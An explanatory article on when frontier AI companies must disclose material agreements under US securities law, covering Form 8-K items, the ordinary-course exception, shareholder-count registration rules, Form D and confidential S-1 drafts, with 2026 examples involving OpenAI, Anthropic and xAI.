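# When Private Frontier AI Companies Must Disclose Material Agreements

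## Which agreements matter, and which AI companies are still private

A material agreement is a contract that would matter to a reasonable investor in the company that signs it. Companies with shares on a US stock exchange must report many such contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days. A private company, one whose shares are neither listed nor registered with the SEC, has no such duty. It can commit to spending billions of dollars and tell only its investors and the other party to the contract.

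The reporting rule exists to protect people who trade shares, but legislators often have to rely on the same filings to learn how quickly a frontier AI company can grow, what governments may do with its models, or who controls it. Frontier AI companies are the handful of firms that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and some are private or were until recently. Where there are no filings, legislators depend on what the company chooses to announce and what journalists find out.

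### What "material" means

According to the SEC's *How to Read an 8-K*, a guide for ordinary investors, information is generally material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it important in making an investment decision. A five-year bank loan or a long lease can qualify. A retail chain's lease on one more shop generally falls outside the reporting rule because signing such leases is a normal part of its business. Guidance for companies that the SEC (2017) keeps up to date repeats the Supreme Court's slightly broader wording, under which a fact is also material if it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available.

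The materiality test has no dollar threshold, so the same contract can be material for one company and not for another. A billion-dollar cloud contract could decide a start-up's future but barely show in the accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent. The test also considers only what matters to investors, so even a listed company may not have to disclose a contract that lets an intelligence agency use its model. Such a contract may bring in a tiny share of revenue and still be the one an oversight committee most wants to know about.

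### The five parts of a disclosure rule

A corporate disclosure rule has to specify what triggers disclosure, what the company must disclose, to whom, by when, and with what exceptions. Form 8-K, which companies use to report specified events to the SEC, covers all five clearly. Its present structure dates from 2004.

A disclosure rule specifies which companies it covers and which events start the filing deadline. Form 8-K covers reporting companies, which must file annual, quarterly and event reports with the SEC. They must disclose when they enter into a "material definitive agreement" outside the ordinary course of business, where "definitive" means that one side can enforce it. The SEC first proposed to include letters of intent, but companies objected that few such letters lead to completed deals and that publishing them would cause competitive harm and feed speculation. The SEC removed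 them in *Additional Form 8-K Disclosure Requirements and Acceleration of Filing Date* (2004), the release that adopted the current rule. Form 8-K doesn't cover private companies, however large their contracts are.

The company must disclose the agreement's date, the parties and a brief description of the terms that are material to the company. It must also describe any other material relationship it has with the parties. This matters in AI because a cloud provider can be both a supplier and a shareholder. The company can wait until its next quarterly or annual report to file the contract itself.

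Anyone can read a Form 8-K, because the reports go onto EDGAR, the SEC's free online database. Other rules send information to an official who keeps it confidential, so a company can comply in full while the public learns nothing. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is in roughly that position. SEC staff have its draft Form S-1, the registration statement that a company files before it sells shares to the US public, but the draft has not been made public.

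In 2002 the SEC proposed a deadline of two business days for disclosing material agreements. Some commenters asked for as many as ten, and the agency settled on four. For private companies, a better measure is the disclosure lag, the time between an agreement's date and its first appearance in public, because it can be calculated from those two dates even where no deadline applies.

The ordinary-course exception could cover AI developers' purchases of computing power, since these are arguably part of their everyday business. Form 8-K also has a narrow national security exception for reports of cyberattacks. The Attorney General can delay such a report by finding that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, but the SEC notes that requesting this finding does not extend the deadline. Foreign companies that file their annual reports on Forms 20-F or 40-F do not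 have to file Form 8-K on the four-day timetable, so a French or Chinese developer could list in New York and still not be subject to it.

### Three kinds of event that bear on safety

Safety oversight means that regulators, legislators, independent trustees or the public scrutinize how a company manages the dangers of its AI systems. Most of a company's contracts have nothing to do with this oversight, but three kinds of event do.

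Compute deals, the contracts for chips, cloud capacity and data centres, show how fast a company can scale. Large data centres take a long time to build, so a contract for capacity two or three years out is one of the earliest signs outsiders can see of how big a model the company could train, and when. The contract also shows which suppliers the company depends on. A supplier that can cut off capacity, or that also owns shares, has influence over the developer even if it never uses that influence. A company that has promised huge payments needs revenue to meet them, which gives it a reason to release models sooner. How strong that pressure is depends on terms that headline figures usually leave out, such as whether the company can cancel and how much of the total is optional.

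Government contracts matter because they set what a model may be used for. A developer's published usage policy lists what ordinary customers may not do, but a ministry or an army can negotiate its own terms. Someone who has read only the policy may therefore be wrong about whether the police can use the model to search citizens' messages, or whether the armed forces can use it to help pick targets. Secrecy is easier to justify for these contracts than for compute agreements, since a state can have sound reasons to hide an intelligence programme. But those reasons justify withholding operational details much more easily than withholding the list of forbidden uses.

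Ownership changes decide who can override safety commitments. Many of these commitments are promises by management, and whoever can replace the management can drop them. The shareholder register does not always show who has that power. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, had already merged with the social network X when Elon Musk merged it with SpaceX, his rocket company, in February 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the deal valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion. Neither xAI nor SpaceX had listed shares at the time, so the four-day rule did not apply to the merger. The merger gave xAI a new parent, but Musk kept control because he led both companies and held more than 80 per cent of the votes after SpaceX listed.

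At Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, special bodies hold powers that investors would usually have. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the company's directors. A nonprofit formally controls OpenAI, which is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. An unannounced change to either arrangement could matter more for safety than the sale of a large block of shares.

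### Who is private in December 2026

A year earlier, the three best-known independent American developers were all private. SpaceX, which includes xAI, began trading on Nasdaq on 12 June 2026 under the ticker SPCX, as Gioino (2026) reported for *Fortune*. Anthropic followed on 19 November under the ticker ANT. It raised $81.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's $75 billion to become the largest initial public offering (IPO) in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Before the offering, Anthropic publicly disclosed its computing commitments in its Form S-1.

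OpenAI also began the process of going public, then delayed it. In June it announced that it had submitted confidential paperwork to the SEC. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, told *Fortune* that "given everything happening with safety" this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and ruled out 2026. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether it was easier to talk about an apocalyptic future than about present concerns. OpenAI's finances give some support to that suspicion. By 1 December it expected to list in the first half of 2027 and had cut the size of a private share sale because investor interest fell short, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Whatever the reasons for the delay, it also postpones the date when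 OpenAI must report its material contracts.

| Developer | Status in December 2026 | Who reports to the SEC |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private; confidential draft S-1 since June 2026; expects to list in the first half of 2027 | Nobody |
| Anthropic | On Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | Anthropic |
| xAI (now trading as SpaceXSI) | Subsidiary of SpaceX, on Nasdaq since 12 June 2026 | SpaceX |
| Google DeepMind | Subsidiary of Alphabet, a long-listed company | Alphabet |
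| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | Long-listed companies | Each company |
| Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab (US) | Private at the end of 2025 | Nobody, while private |
| Mistral AI (France), DeepSeek (China) | Private at the end of 2025 | Nobody, while private |

The last two rows carry an earlier date because the status of smaller developers can change within months, as Anthropic's did. Two former OpenAI executives started the American firms in those rows. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab.

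A developer's contracts do not automatically become public when its parent is listed. The SEC tells companies that a subsidiary's agreement triggers a Form 8-K if it is material to the registrant, which for xAI means SpaceX. A data-centre contract that would have been critical to xAI as a separate company therefore does not trigger a filing unless it is also material to SpaceX, a rocket, satellite and AI group that the market valued at about $2 trillion on its first day of trading. The same test has applied to Google DeepMind for years. Anthropic has no larger parent whose size could make its contracts immaterial, so it may turn out to be the easiest developer in the table to track.

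### Private does not mean secret

Private companies often announce partnerships to impress customers, recruits and future investors, and a listed counterparty may have to report its side of a contract. But the private company itself has no obligation to disclose its deals, which affects when it announces them, how complete the announcements are, and what happens if they are wrong.

OpenAI said it announced its filing in June because it expected the news to leak, adding that some of the things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company" (Fortune, *'We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it'*, 2026). No rule set the date, and the company could have waited if it had thought the filing would stay secret. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had said in April that OpenAI was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", for example in how it measured revenue. But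 these practices were internal, and in June the company, then valued at $852 billion, had not said publicly how much money it was making.

Press reports on OpenAI's autumn share sale gave an incomplete picture. In late October, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) cited unnamed sources for a round of up to $30 billion from investors in the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue. Two weeks later, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) gave a figure of $11 billion. By December, EconoTimes put the ceiling at $20 billion, with the round still open. These figures could all have been right when published, since the plan kept changing, but an outsider cannot tell which were based on signed contracts and which were amounts OpenAI hoped to raise.

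A reporting company would have had less discretion over disclosure. According to the SEC, Form 8-K requires such a company to report private sales of more than 1 per cent of its outstanding shares of a class. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, $20 billion buys about 1.6 per cent of the company and $11 billion buys a little under 0.9 per cent. The threshold applies to each class of shares, so even an $11 billion sale might exceed it.

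Investors in a private funding round know more about the company than everyone else does, and the law allows this. An SEC rule called Regulation FD generally requires a listed company to give material information to the public at the same time as to market professionals. A private company can show its contracts to a chosen fund under a confidentiality agreement and leave regulators to learn about the round from the press.

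Liability for error is the subtlest of the differences, because US anti-fraud law also applies to private companies. Its main provision, Rule 10b-5, covers private shares as well as listed ones, and in 2018 the SEC brought fraud charges against Theranos, a blood-testing company that never listed. Since 2004, a safe harbour has protected listed companies from Rule 10b-5 claims based only on a failure to file certain Form 8-K items. It does not cover the content of the reports they do file, which must include any further information needed to keep them from being misleading. The SEC can also act against a company that files late or not at all.

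A private company's press release has no required contents, so it can give a compute deal's headline value and leave out the supplier's right to cancel. An investor who bought shares relying on that release might have a claim, but a legislator who planned a hearing around it, or a safety researcher who used it to forecast the next training run, would have none under securities law.

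## How listed companies must report material contracts

A listed company reports a contract under one of the items of Form 8-K, and the item determines how much the company must reveal. Item 1.01 covers entering into a material agreement, Item 1.02 covers ending one early, and Item 2.03 covers taking on debt or a lease. All three have a four-day deadline. An AI developer's largest contracts are usually for computing power, and it is hard to say whether Item 1.01 covers them.

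### Signing a contract

Item 1.01 applies only to enforceable agreements, so it normally doesn't cover a letter of intent, which either side can still abandon. But a binding promise in the letter, such as a promise not to negotiate with anyone else, could be covered if it is material.

A listed company must report a binding material contract even if the contract is subject to conditions. If a developer agrees to rent a data centre provided the landlord first gets a power connection, it has a reportable agreement on the day it signs, even if nobody ever builds the data centre. A company can announce a non-binding $100 billion "partnership" without having to report it to the SEC, but if it signs a binding $10 billion contract months later, it has four business days to report that contract.

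The count starts on the first business day after the signing. According to the law firm WilmerHale's guide *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024), a company that signs on a Monday must report by Friday, and one that signs on a Friday, Saturday or Sunday has until the following Thursday. Federal holidays do not count, so a contract signed on Wednesday 25 November 2026, the day before Thanksgiving, had to be reported by Wednesday 2 December. A company that files a quarterly or annual report within the four days can disclose the contract there instead, so anyone who reads only 8-Ks may miss it.

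A company must also report a material amendment, even if it never reported the original contract. But if a contract was minor when the company signed it and became important later, the company does not have to file a Form 8-K. The SEC's staff say it only has to file the contract with the periodic report for the period in which it became material. Cloud contracts can grow this way because customers often pay for what they use. A start-up that signs up for modest capacity and is spending billions three years later may never have had to report the contract under Item 1.01, unless it renegotiated.

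The company must summarize the contract in the Form 8-K itself, not just attach the contract and refer to it, but the summary can be short. The SEC originally proposed that every summary cover each side's rights and obligations, the contract's duration and how it can end. The final rule requires these only where they are material to the company. The company must therefore use its own judgement about whether to mention a supplier's right to cancel in its first report on a compute deal, subject to the general ban on misleading omissions. SEC staff have published a list of terms that companies should generally treat as material in merger agreements, including the price, financing and closing conditions, but they offer no such list for supply contracts.

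A company can file the contract itself much later. In an SEC staff example that PwC reproduces, a company signs in early April and files the full text with its second-quarter report. Larger companies have 40 days after the quarter ends to publish that report, so the public might wait until 9 August to read a contract signed on 2 April. Since 2022 the staff have encouraged companies to attach merger agreements to the Form 8-K, though the rule still allows them to wait. The staff argue that formatting a contract for EDGAR no longer takes long and that companies no longer need permission to redact sensitive terms.

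A company registering with the SEC for the first time must also file the material contracts it signed outside the ordinary course of business in the previous two years, including those it has already completed. When a developer goes public, this can reveal agreements it made while it was private.

### Ending a contract, and borrowing

Under Item 1.02, a company must report that a material agreement has ended early, describe the circumstances and disclose any material penalty it has to pay. The deadline runs from the notice of termination, even if the contract has months left. In one staff example, the other party gives the required 180 days' notice, and the company must report the termination even though it honestly expects to persuade the other party to stay. If a cloud provider gave an AI developer such a notice, outsiders could learn of it almost six months before the developer lost the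 capacity.

A listed company doesn't have to report a contract that simply expires, so two commercially very similar contracts can be treated differently. If a contract renews every June unless one side objects in January, sending the objection triggers a report. If the contract instead ends every June unless one side asks in January to renew it, and neither asks, it lapses without a report. A company that wanted to part quietly from a supplier would prefer the second arrangement.

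Item 2.03 covers long-term debt, leases, and short-term borrowing outside the ordinary course of business. The ordinary-course exception applies only to short-term borrowing, so a company must report a material lease even if it signs leases routinely. The report must give the amount, the payment terms and anything that could make the debt grow or fall due early. If a company borrows under a single facility in stages that are individually immaterial, it must report once they become material together. Item 1.01 has no equivalent instruction for a series of small contracts.

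The item also covers guarantees and similar commitments that stay off the company's balance sheet, and the company must state the most it might have to pay under them. Separate companies often borrow the money to build data centres, and a developer that guarantees such a loan has to report the guarantee if it is material. If an obligation arises from a deal to which neither the company nor its affiliates are parties, the company can have up to eight business days to report it.

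Under accounting rules, a cloud contract is broadly a lease if the customer rents particular machines and controls how they are used, and a service if the customer buys an amount of computing that the provider can supply from any machines it chooses. Two contracts for the same number of chips could therefore be treated differently under Item 2.03.

### Whether a cloud contract is "ordinary course"

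Item 1.01 excludes contracts made in the ordinary course of business, using the test in Item 601(b)(10) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on the content of company filings. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), a contract is ordinary course if it "ordinarily accompanies the kind of business" the company conducts. On a plain reading, that covers computing power, which an AI developer buys much as an airline buys fuel. A bigger bill does not make it a different kind of contract. On this reading, a listed developer could sign a $30 billion cloud contract and file nothing.

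But a company must still report an ordinary-course contract if its business is "substantially dependent" on it. One of the rule's examples is a continuing contract to buy the major part of the goods or services the company needs. Suppose the $30 billion contract runs for five years, at $6 billion a year. If the developer spends $10 billion a year on computing, the contract supplies 60 per cent of it and the developer must report it. If the developer spends $20 billion, the share is 30 per cent and the example does not apply. The rule does not specify whether to measure the share against the company's current needs or its needs when the capacity arrives. For a company that doubles its computing every year, that choice could determine whether it has to report the contract.

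This can work badly for anyone trying to follow the industry. A developer with one supplier has to report its contract, while a developer that spends three times as much across four suppliers may not have to report any. The second developer can't be sure it is exempt, since buying the "major part" from one supplier is only an example of dependence. If only one of its suppliers has the chips it needs to train its largest models, the business arguably depends on that contract, whatever its share of total purchases. Still, a careful lawyer could defend not reporting the contract, and the SEC staff's published answers on Item 1.01 do not address the point.

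A company must report three other kinds of ordinary-course contract. The first is a contract with a director, an officer or a shareholder named in its filings, except for purchases of certain assets at a market price. The second is a purchase or sale of property or equipment worth more than 15 per cent of its fixed assets, and the third is a material lease of property described in its filings. The first kind matters most for AI, because cloud providers also invest in developers. If a developer's prospectus names a supplier as a large shareholder, the developer must report its contracts with that supplier unless they are immaterial, even if it has many other suppliers. The 15 per cent test applies to developers that buy chips outright. A developer with $10 billion of fixed assets must report a chip order worth more than $1.5 billion, and the threshold is much lower for one that has always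 rented its computing, because it owns less equipment.

| What the developer signs | Relevant test | Must it file a Form 8-K if the deal is material? |
|---|---|---|
| One contract for more than half its computing | Substantial dependence | Yes |
| Four contracts of similar size with four providers | Substantial dependence | Arguably not |
| A contract with a provider that its filings name as a shareholder | Named shareholder | Yes |
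| An order for chips worth over 15 per cent of its fixed assets | Property test | Yes |
| A lease on a data centre | Item 2.03 | Yes |
| A letter of intent | Enforceability | No |

The seller has to apply the same tests. Selling cloud capacity is ordinary business for a cloud company, but a small one that sells most of its capacity to a single developer depends on that customer and has to report the contract. The deal can therefore become public even if the developer is private.

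A company that is unsure whether it must report a contract can do so voluntarily under Item 8.01, which has no deadline and lets the company decide most of the contents. An Item 8.01 announcement therefore doesn't show that the company thought it had a duty to report. Anthropic and SpaceX, xAI's parent, are also subject to Nasdaq's listing rules, which require prompt disclosure of material information and have no ordinary-course exception. But Nasdaq, not the SEC, enforces those rules, and they give companies some room to withhold information as long as they can keep it confidential.

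### What the company can black out

When the company files the contract, Item 601(b)(10)(iv) allows it to redact any term that is not material and that it actually treats as private. It must mark each redaction with brackets and put a notice on the first page. The copy of the rule in Deloitte's *Subpart 229.600* applies the same redaction test to merger agreements. The company can also leave out schedules that contain nothing material, provided it lists what they cover. Cloud contracts often put prices and delivery dates in the schedules.

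Listed companies used to need the SEC's permission to redact terms from the material contracts they filed. The SEC (2019) changed its rules so that companies could redact first and justify it only if asked, but they still had to believe that publishing the term would probably harm them competitively. In November 2020 the SEC adopted rules that dropped this condition. Troutman Pepper (2020) explained that the new test more closely follows the Supreme Court's definition of "confidential" in freedom of information law. It is easier to meet, since most companies treat nearly all their contract terms as private.

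SEC staff can ask for the full contract and the company's reasons for redacting it. Skadden (2024), another law firm, expects them to focus on whether the redacted terms are material and whether the company keeps them private. If the staff find the reasons inadequate, they can make the company restore the text. If the company has followed the right procedure, the staff return or destroy the full copy after the review, so a congressional committee could not get it from the SEC afterwards.

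A company that redacts a term is claiming that the term doesn't matter to investors. This is hard to defend for the price of a developer's main input. It's easier to defend for a clause on how a data centre protects the developer's models from theft, or on who may inspect the data centre. A safety regulator would want to read those clauses, but the test doesn't depend on whether a term matters to such a regulator.

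Most research on redaction comes from the years when companies had to ask permission first. *Redacted Disclosure* (Verrecchia and Weber, 2006) compared companies that had asked to withhold contract terms with companies that had not. It found that redaction was more common in competitive industries, as one would expect if companies were protecting commercial secrets. The drawback was that the shares of companies that redacted were less liquid, with wider gaps between the prices at which people could buy and sell.

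*Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone, Floros and Johnson, 2016) found that nearly 40 per cent of the companies it studied had redacted something when going public. These companies sold their shares at a larger discount to the price the market then set, which suggests that investors want compensation for what they cannot see. Neither study can show how much companies redact now that they decide for themselves, and the exhibits in Anthropic's registration statement were redacted under this newer system.

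### State secrets and stolen models

Exchange Act Rule 0-6 bars a company from including classified information in anything it files with the SEC, even if the form would otherwise require it. The company instead files a statement from the relevant government department that the material is classified or that a decision on classification is pending. The rule does not cover a contract that an agency would merely prefer to keep confidential. For such a contract, the company has to rely on redaction or on the ordinary-course exception. The exception will often be enough, since licensing a model to a ministry is part of a developer's ordinary business.

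Form 8-K's national security delay, in Item 1.05, applies only to reports of material cyberattacks, not to contract reports. If hackers stole a listed developer's model weights (the files that make up a trained model), Item 1.05 would apply. The four-day reporting period starts when the company decides the attack is material, which can be well after the attack.

A company can delay the report only if the Attorney General notifies the SEC of the risk in writing before the deadline. The first delay can last up to 30 days. The Attorney General can extend it by another 30 and, in extraordinary circumstances, by 60 more. Any further delay would need an exemption from the SEC. If the Attorney General gives notice sooner that the danger has passed, the company has four business days from that notice to report. Consulting the FBI does not in itself make the attack material. Banking groups have petitioned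 to remove the whole item, and the SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* collects the responses.

### How fast is four days?

During the four days, people inside the company know about the event and most investors do not. *The 8-K Trading Gap* (Cohen, Jackson and Mitts, 2015) studied how insiders traded in that time. According to Friedman Kaplan's *8-K Gap*, the study digitised more than 160,000 Forms 8-K from a ten-year period and excluded types that were unlikely to offer a trading opportunity. In almost half of the remaining cases, the company filed its report or put out a press release on the day of the event. In most of the others, disclosure came one or four trading days later, and insiders traded more where the gap was longest.

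The magazine CFO reported that the researchers analysed nearly 43,000 trades from 2004 to 2014 that insiders made within the gap. On average the insiders beat a broad market index by about 0.4 percentage points. This small edge doesn't show that any particular insider acted on the unreported event. According to Columbia Law School's *Public Company Insiders Regularly Profit by Trading on Information*, the paper did not consider whether the trades were illegal.

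Mondaq's *Bills Introduced to Address 8-K Trading Gap* recounts that Senator Chris Van Hollen said in 2017 he was working on a bill to stop such trades, and that the SEC's chair at the time, Jay Clayton, seemed to approve of the idea. The House passed a version in 2020, but the Senate did not pass it. For anyone who wants to know about contracts quickly, the finding about timing is more useful than the finding about profits. Companies have at most four days to report, and in about half of cases they used none of that time.

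The EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires a company whose securities trade on an EU market to publish inside information that directly concerns it "as soon as possible", rather than listing reportable events or setting a deadline in days. Inside information means precise, unpublished information that would be likely to have a significant effect on the price of the securities. The regulation has no ordinary-course exception, so an AI developer would not have to decide whether a cloud contract was normal business, only whether the news was likely to move its shares significantly.

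In exchange, a European company can delay disclosure, which Form 8-K doesn't allow for contracts. It can do so if immediate publication would probably harm its legitimate interests and it can keep the information confidential. Until June 2026, the delay also could not be likely to mislead the public. Since then, the EU has instead required that the withheld information not contradict the company's latest public statements on the same matter. The company must tell its regulator about the delay once it publishes.

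The EU also changed its rules for deals that companies negotiate in stages. Until June 2026, an intermediate step such as a letter of intent could be inside information that the company had to publish or formally delay publishing. Now the company has to publish only the final event. This brings the EU closer to the American position on letters of intent, although trading on knowledge of an intermediate step is still illegal. The UK kept the older version of the regulation when it left the EU, so a company listed in London might still have to disclose a letter of intent for a very large compute deal.

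Hong Kong requires listed companies to disclose inside information "as soon as reasonably practicable" after they learn of it. This duty, in Part XIVA of the Securities and Futures Ordinance, has safe harbours for incomplete negotiations and trade secrets, as long as the company keeps the information confidential. The duty applies directly to some frontier AI developers, because the Chinese companies Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

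In theory, a duty to publish as soon as possible is faster than one with a four-day limit, and it covers contracts that Item 1.01 misses. But outsiders can't easily tell when a company has broken it, because someone has to show that the news was likely to move the price and that the company had no good reason to wait. Under Item 1.01, anyone can compare the date of the contract with the date of the report, at least once the company accepts that the item applies.

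### Changes the SEC proposed in 2026

In 2026, the SEC proposed lighter reporting rules, mainly for periodic reports, share offerings and executive pay. These main proposals would not change which contract events companies must report on Form 8-K, but they could affect how soon the public sees a full contract.

In May the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter, on a new Form 10-S. Its chair, Paul Atkins, said the existing rules had kept companies and investors from choosing the frequency that suited them, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*. The proposal met considerable opposition. Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026) noted that the comment period had closed by 1 September.

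A second proposal from May, the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), would reduce five categories of company to two, with a threshold of $2 billion for the stricter one. It would also give the smallest companies longer to file their periodic reports. Neither change would help Anthropic, which raised about forty times the $2 billion threshold in its share offering alone.

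The SEC is also reviewing Regulation S-K as a whole. Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, asked for comments in January, and the SEC received more than 100 letters. Some suggested a general materiality test that would let companies omit immaterial information even where a specific rule requires it. Thomson Reuters' *SEC's Atkins Says No-Action Policy Shift Yields Few Proxy Season Disruptions* reported in July that the agency planned a proposal for the autumn. A general test would probably change little for compute contracts, because the rules on contracts already have their own materiality tests.

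In November, the SEC proposed changes to what companies disclose about executive pay. The proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), would also amend Item 601, the exhibits rule. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that the existing requirements remain in effect until the SEC adopts a final rule.

Half-yearly reporting would matter most for contracts. Suppose a large company signs a material agreement on 1 July. Today it has to file the text with its third-quarter report, by about 9 November. If it reported every six months and the SEC kept the exhibit rule unchanged, it could wait until its annual report, around 1 March, which would extend the delay from a little over four months to eight. Until then, the only public account of the contract would be the Form 8-K summary due within four business days, and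 the company would still decide which terms were material enough to include. The law firm SRFC expects that companies reporting half-yearly might file more Forms 8-K to cover material news between reports.

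## Why these duties do not reach private companies

A company has to file Forms 8-K only if it has registered its securities with the SEC. It can choose to do so by listing its shares or selling securities to the public. The law can also require a company to register once it has too many shareholders, but the rules for counting shareholders let even very large companies avoid this.

### Three routes into SEC reporting

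The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 forbids brokers from trading a security on a national exchange until the company has registered it. SpaceX and Anthropic therefore had to register their shares before anyone could trade them on Nasdaq.

A registered public offering also triggers reporting duties, even if no exchange lists the securities. Once the SEC declares the registration statement effective, section 15(d) of the Act requires the company to file the usual reports, including Form 8-K. The section covers bonds as well as shares, so a developer that sold registered bonds to the public would have to start reporting its material agreements even if its shares stayed in private hands. Developers can avoid this by selling bonds to large institutions instead, because those sales can be exempt from registration.

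Congress added section 12(g) in 1964 to cover companies that had many shareholders but had never listed on an exchange. According to the SEC, a company must register a class of shares if, on the last day of its financial year, it has more than $10 million in total assets and the class is "held of record" by at least 2,000 people, or by at least 500 who are not accredited investors. It then has 120 days to register. Accredited investors are institutions and people whom the SEC considers able to look after themselves. Individuals usually qualify by earning more than $200,000 a year or having a net worth above $1 million, not counting their home.

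The limit used to be 500 holders of any kind, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes, and it affected large start-ups. In January 2011 Facebook said it expected to pass 500 shareholders that year and to begin publishing financial reports by the end of April 2012. Congress raised the limit in April 2012 through the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act, and Facebook went public the next month.

The test is also slow because it applies on only one day each year. A company that gained its 2,000th holder on 2 January 2026 and still had 2,000 on 31 December would have until 30 April 2027 to register, almost 16 months after crossing the limit. If it were back below the limit by 31 December, it would not have to register.

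### How 10,840 owners become 500 holders

The counting rule in eCFR's *Definition of securities "held of record"* generally treats a person as a holder of record if the company's own records identify them as an owner. An organisation identified this way counts as one person, however many people have invested in it. The JOBS Act also excluded employees from the count if they received their shares under a compensation plan in a sale exempt from registration.

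Suppose a private AI developer has $20 billion in assets and the shareholders in the table below. Some invest through pooled vehicles, which are funds that collect money from many people to buy shares in one company. Many of these funds stay below 100 investors because that exempts them from most investment fund rules.

| Who owns the shares | Owners | Holders of record |
|---|---|---|
| Current and former employees, through compensation plans | 5,000 | 0 |
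| Accredited investors in 60 pooled vehicles, 90 in each | 5,400 | 60 |
| Venture funds, companies and other institutions | 140 | 140 |
| Accredited individuals who own shares directly | 250 | 250 |
| Other individuals who own shares directly | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 10,840 | 500 |

The developer has 10,840 owners but only 500 holders of record, 50 of them not accredited. That is a quarter of the 2,000-holder limit and a tenth of the 500-holder limit for non-accredited investors. If the employees counted, it would have 5,500 holders and would have to register. Because they don't, it could add 1,499 more vehicles of the same size, with nearly 135,000 investors in them, and still have only 1,999 holders of record.

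The rule has a clause against evasion. If a company knows, or has reason to know, that a form of holding shares is used "primarily to circumvent" section 12(g), it must count the people who own shares through it, according to Chan Robles's copy of the rule. The word "primarily" makes this hard to apply, because a pooled vehicle usually has another purpose, such as letting in investors who could not afford the minimum on their own. A developer that did not set up the vehicle can also say it knew nothing of the motive.

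Employees' shares stay out of the count of shareholders only while the employees, or in some cases their relatives, keep them. An outsider who buys the shares is counted, which is one reason private companies restrict sales and prefer to organise them. If 1,000 employees sell to three funds chosen by the company, the company gains at most three holders, whereas it would gain 1,000 if each employee sold to a different outsider.

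### What private companies do have to disclose

A private company that sells shares or debt usually relies on Regulation D, a set of SEC exemptions for private sales, and must file Form D within 15 days of the first sale. The SEC's *Filing a Form D Notice* (2024) defines that date as the day the first investor is "irrevocably contractually committed to invest". If the first investor committed on 1 October 2026, the form was due by 16 October, even if the money came later. Anyone can read the form on EDGAR. The company must update it every year if the sale lasts longer than 12 months, and sooner if certain details change.

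Form D lists the company's executives and directors, the date of the first sale, the amount the company wants to raise, how much it has sold and how many investors have bought. It doesn't include the price per share, the company's valuation or financial statements, and it generally doesn't name the investors. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer and the developer promises to spend the money on the chip maker's products, Form D shows the $10 billion sale but not the promise. A company can also file the form before it has sold anything and enter zero for the amount sold and the number of investors, as the National Law Review explains, so an early filing may only mean that a round is planned. A company doesn't have to file Form D if it relies on the statute's own exemption for private offerings instead of Regulation D.

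Employees get more information than the public does through Rule 701, which exempts shares and options that private companies give their staff as pay from SEC registration. The company must give each recipient a copy of the compensation plan. If it sells more than $10 million of securities this way within 12 months, it must also provide financial statements and a description of the risks before the sale. A frontier AI company usually far exceeds that amount. The notes to the financial statements may show its largest purchase commitments, so employees may know more about its compute spending than lawmakers do. But the company doesn't file any of this with the SEC and can require employees to keep it confidential. In 2018 the SEC fined Credit Karma, a personal finance company that was then private, $160,000 for granting about $13.8 million of options without giving employees the required information.

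Large investors negotiate their own disclosure. The model agreement that the US venture capital industry uses gives major investors annual and quarterly financial statements and usually a budget. In return, they promise confidentiality, and the company can hold back trade secrets. An investor can also ask to see a cloud contract or to approve large commitments, but whether the company agrees depends on how badly it needs the investor's money. These rights normally end when the company goes public. People who invest through a pooled vehicle have a contract with the vehicle, not the company, and may receive very little information.

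Shareholders of a Delaware company also have a right to inspect its records for a proper purpose. In 2025, Delaware narrowed this right mainly to formal documents such as board minutes and annual financial statements. Ordinary commercial contracts are not among them, and companies often ask employees to waive the right when they accept shares.

Anti-fraud law covers private companies too, but it does not require them to file reports. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) merely because a company stayed silent. A private developer that has never mentioned a contract has therefore usually not misled anyone about it, which gives cautious companies a reason to say less.

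### The confidential draft

A company that plans to go public can submit a confidential draft of its registration statement to the SEC and revise it privately in response to staff comments. The JOBS Act created this option for emerging growth companies, which have annual revenue below about $1.2 billion, and SEC staff extended it to all companies in 2017. Anthropic did not tick the emerging growth box on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so it depended on the staff's policy, which the SEC could withdraw without Congress.

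The company must make the registration statement and its earlier drafts public at least 15 days before it starts its road show, the meetings where it presents the offering to investors. Before that, the draft can stay confidential for any length of time. A company that gives up on its offering never has to publish the draft.

Anthropic submitted its draft S-1 to the SEC on 1 June 2026 and filed publicly on 26 October, 147 days later. Its shares began trading on 19 November, so the public had 24 days to read the filing before it could buy them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the compute commitments disclosed in the filing at roughly $800 billion and pointed out a special class of share that gives the founders lasting influence over the company. SEC staff had been reviewing drafts since June, but legislators, who were debating that year how fast AI development should go,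 had no right to see them.

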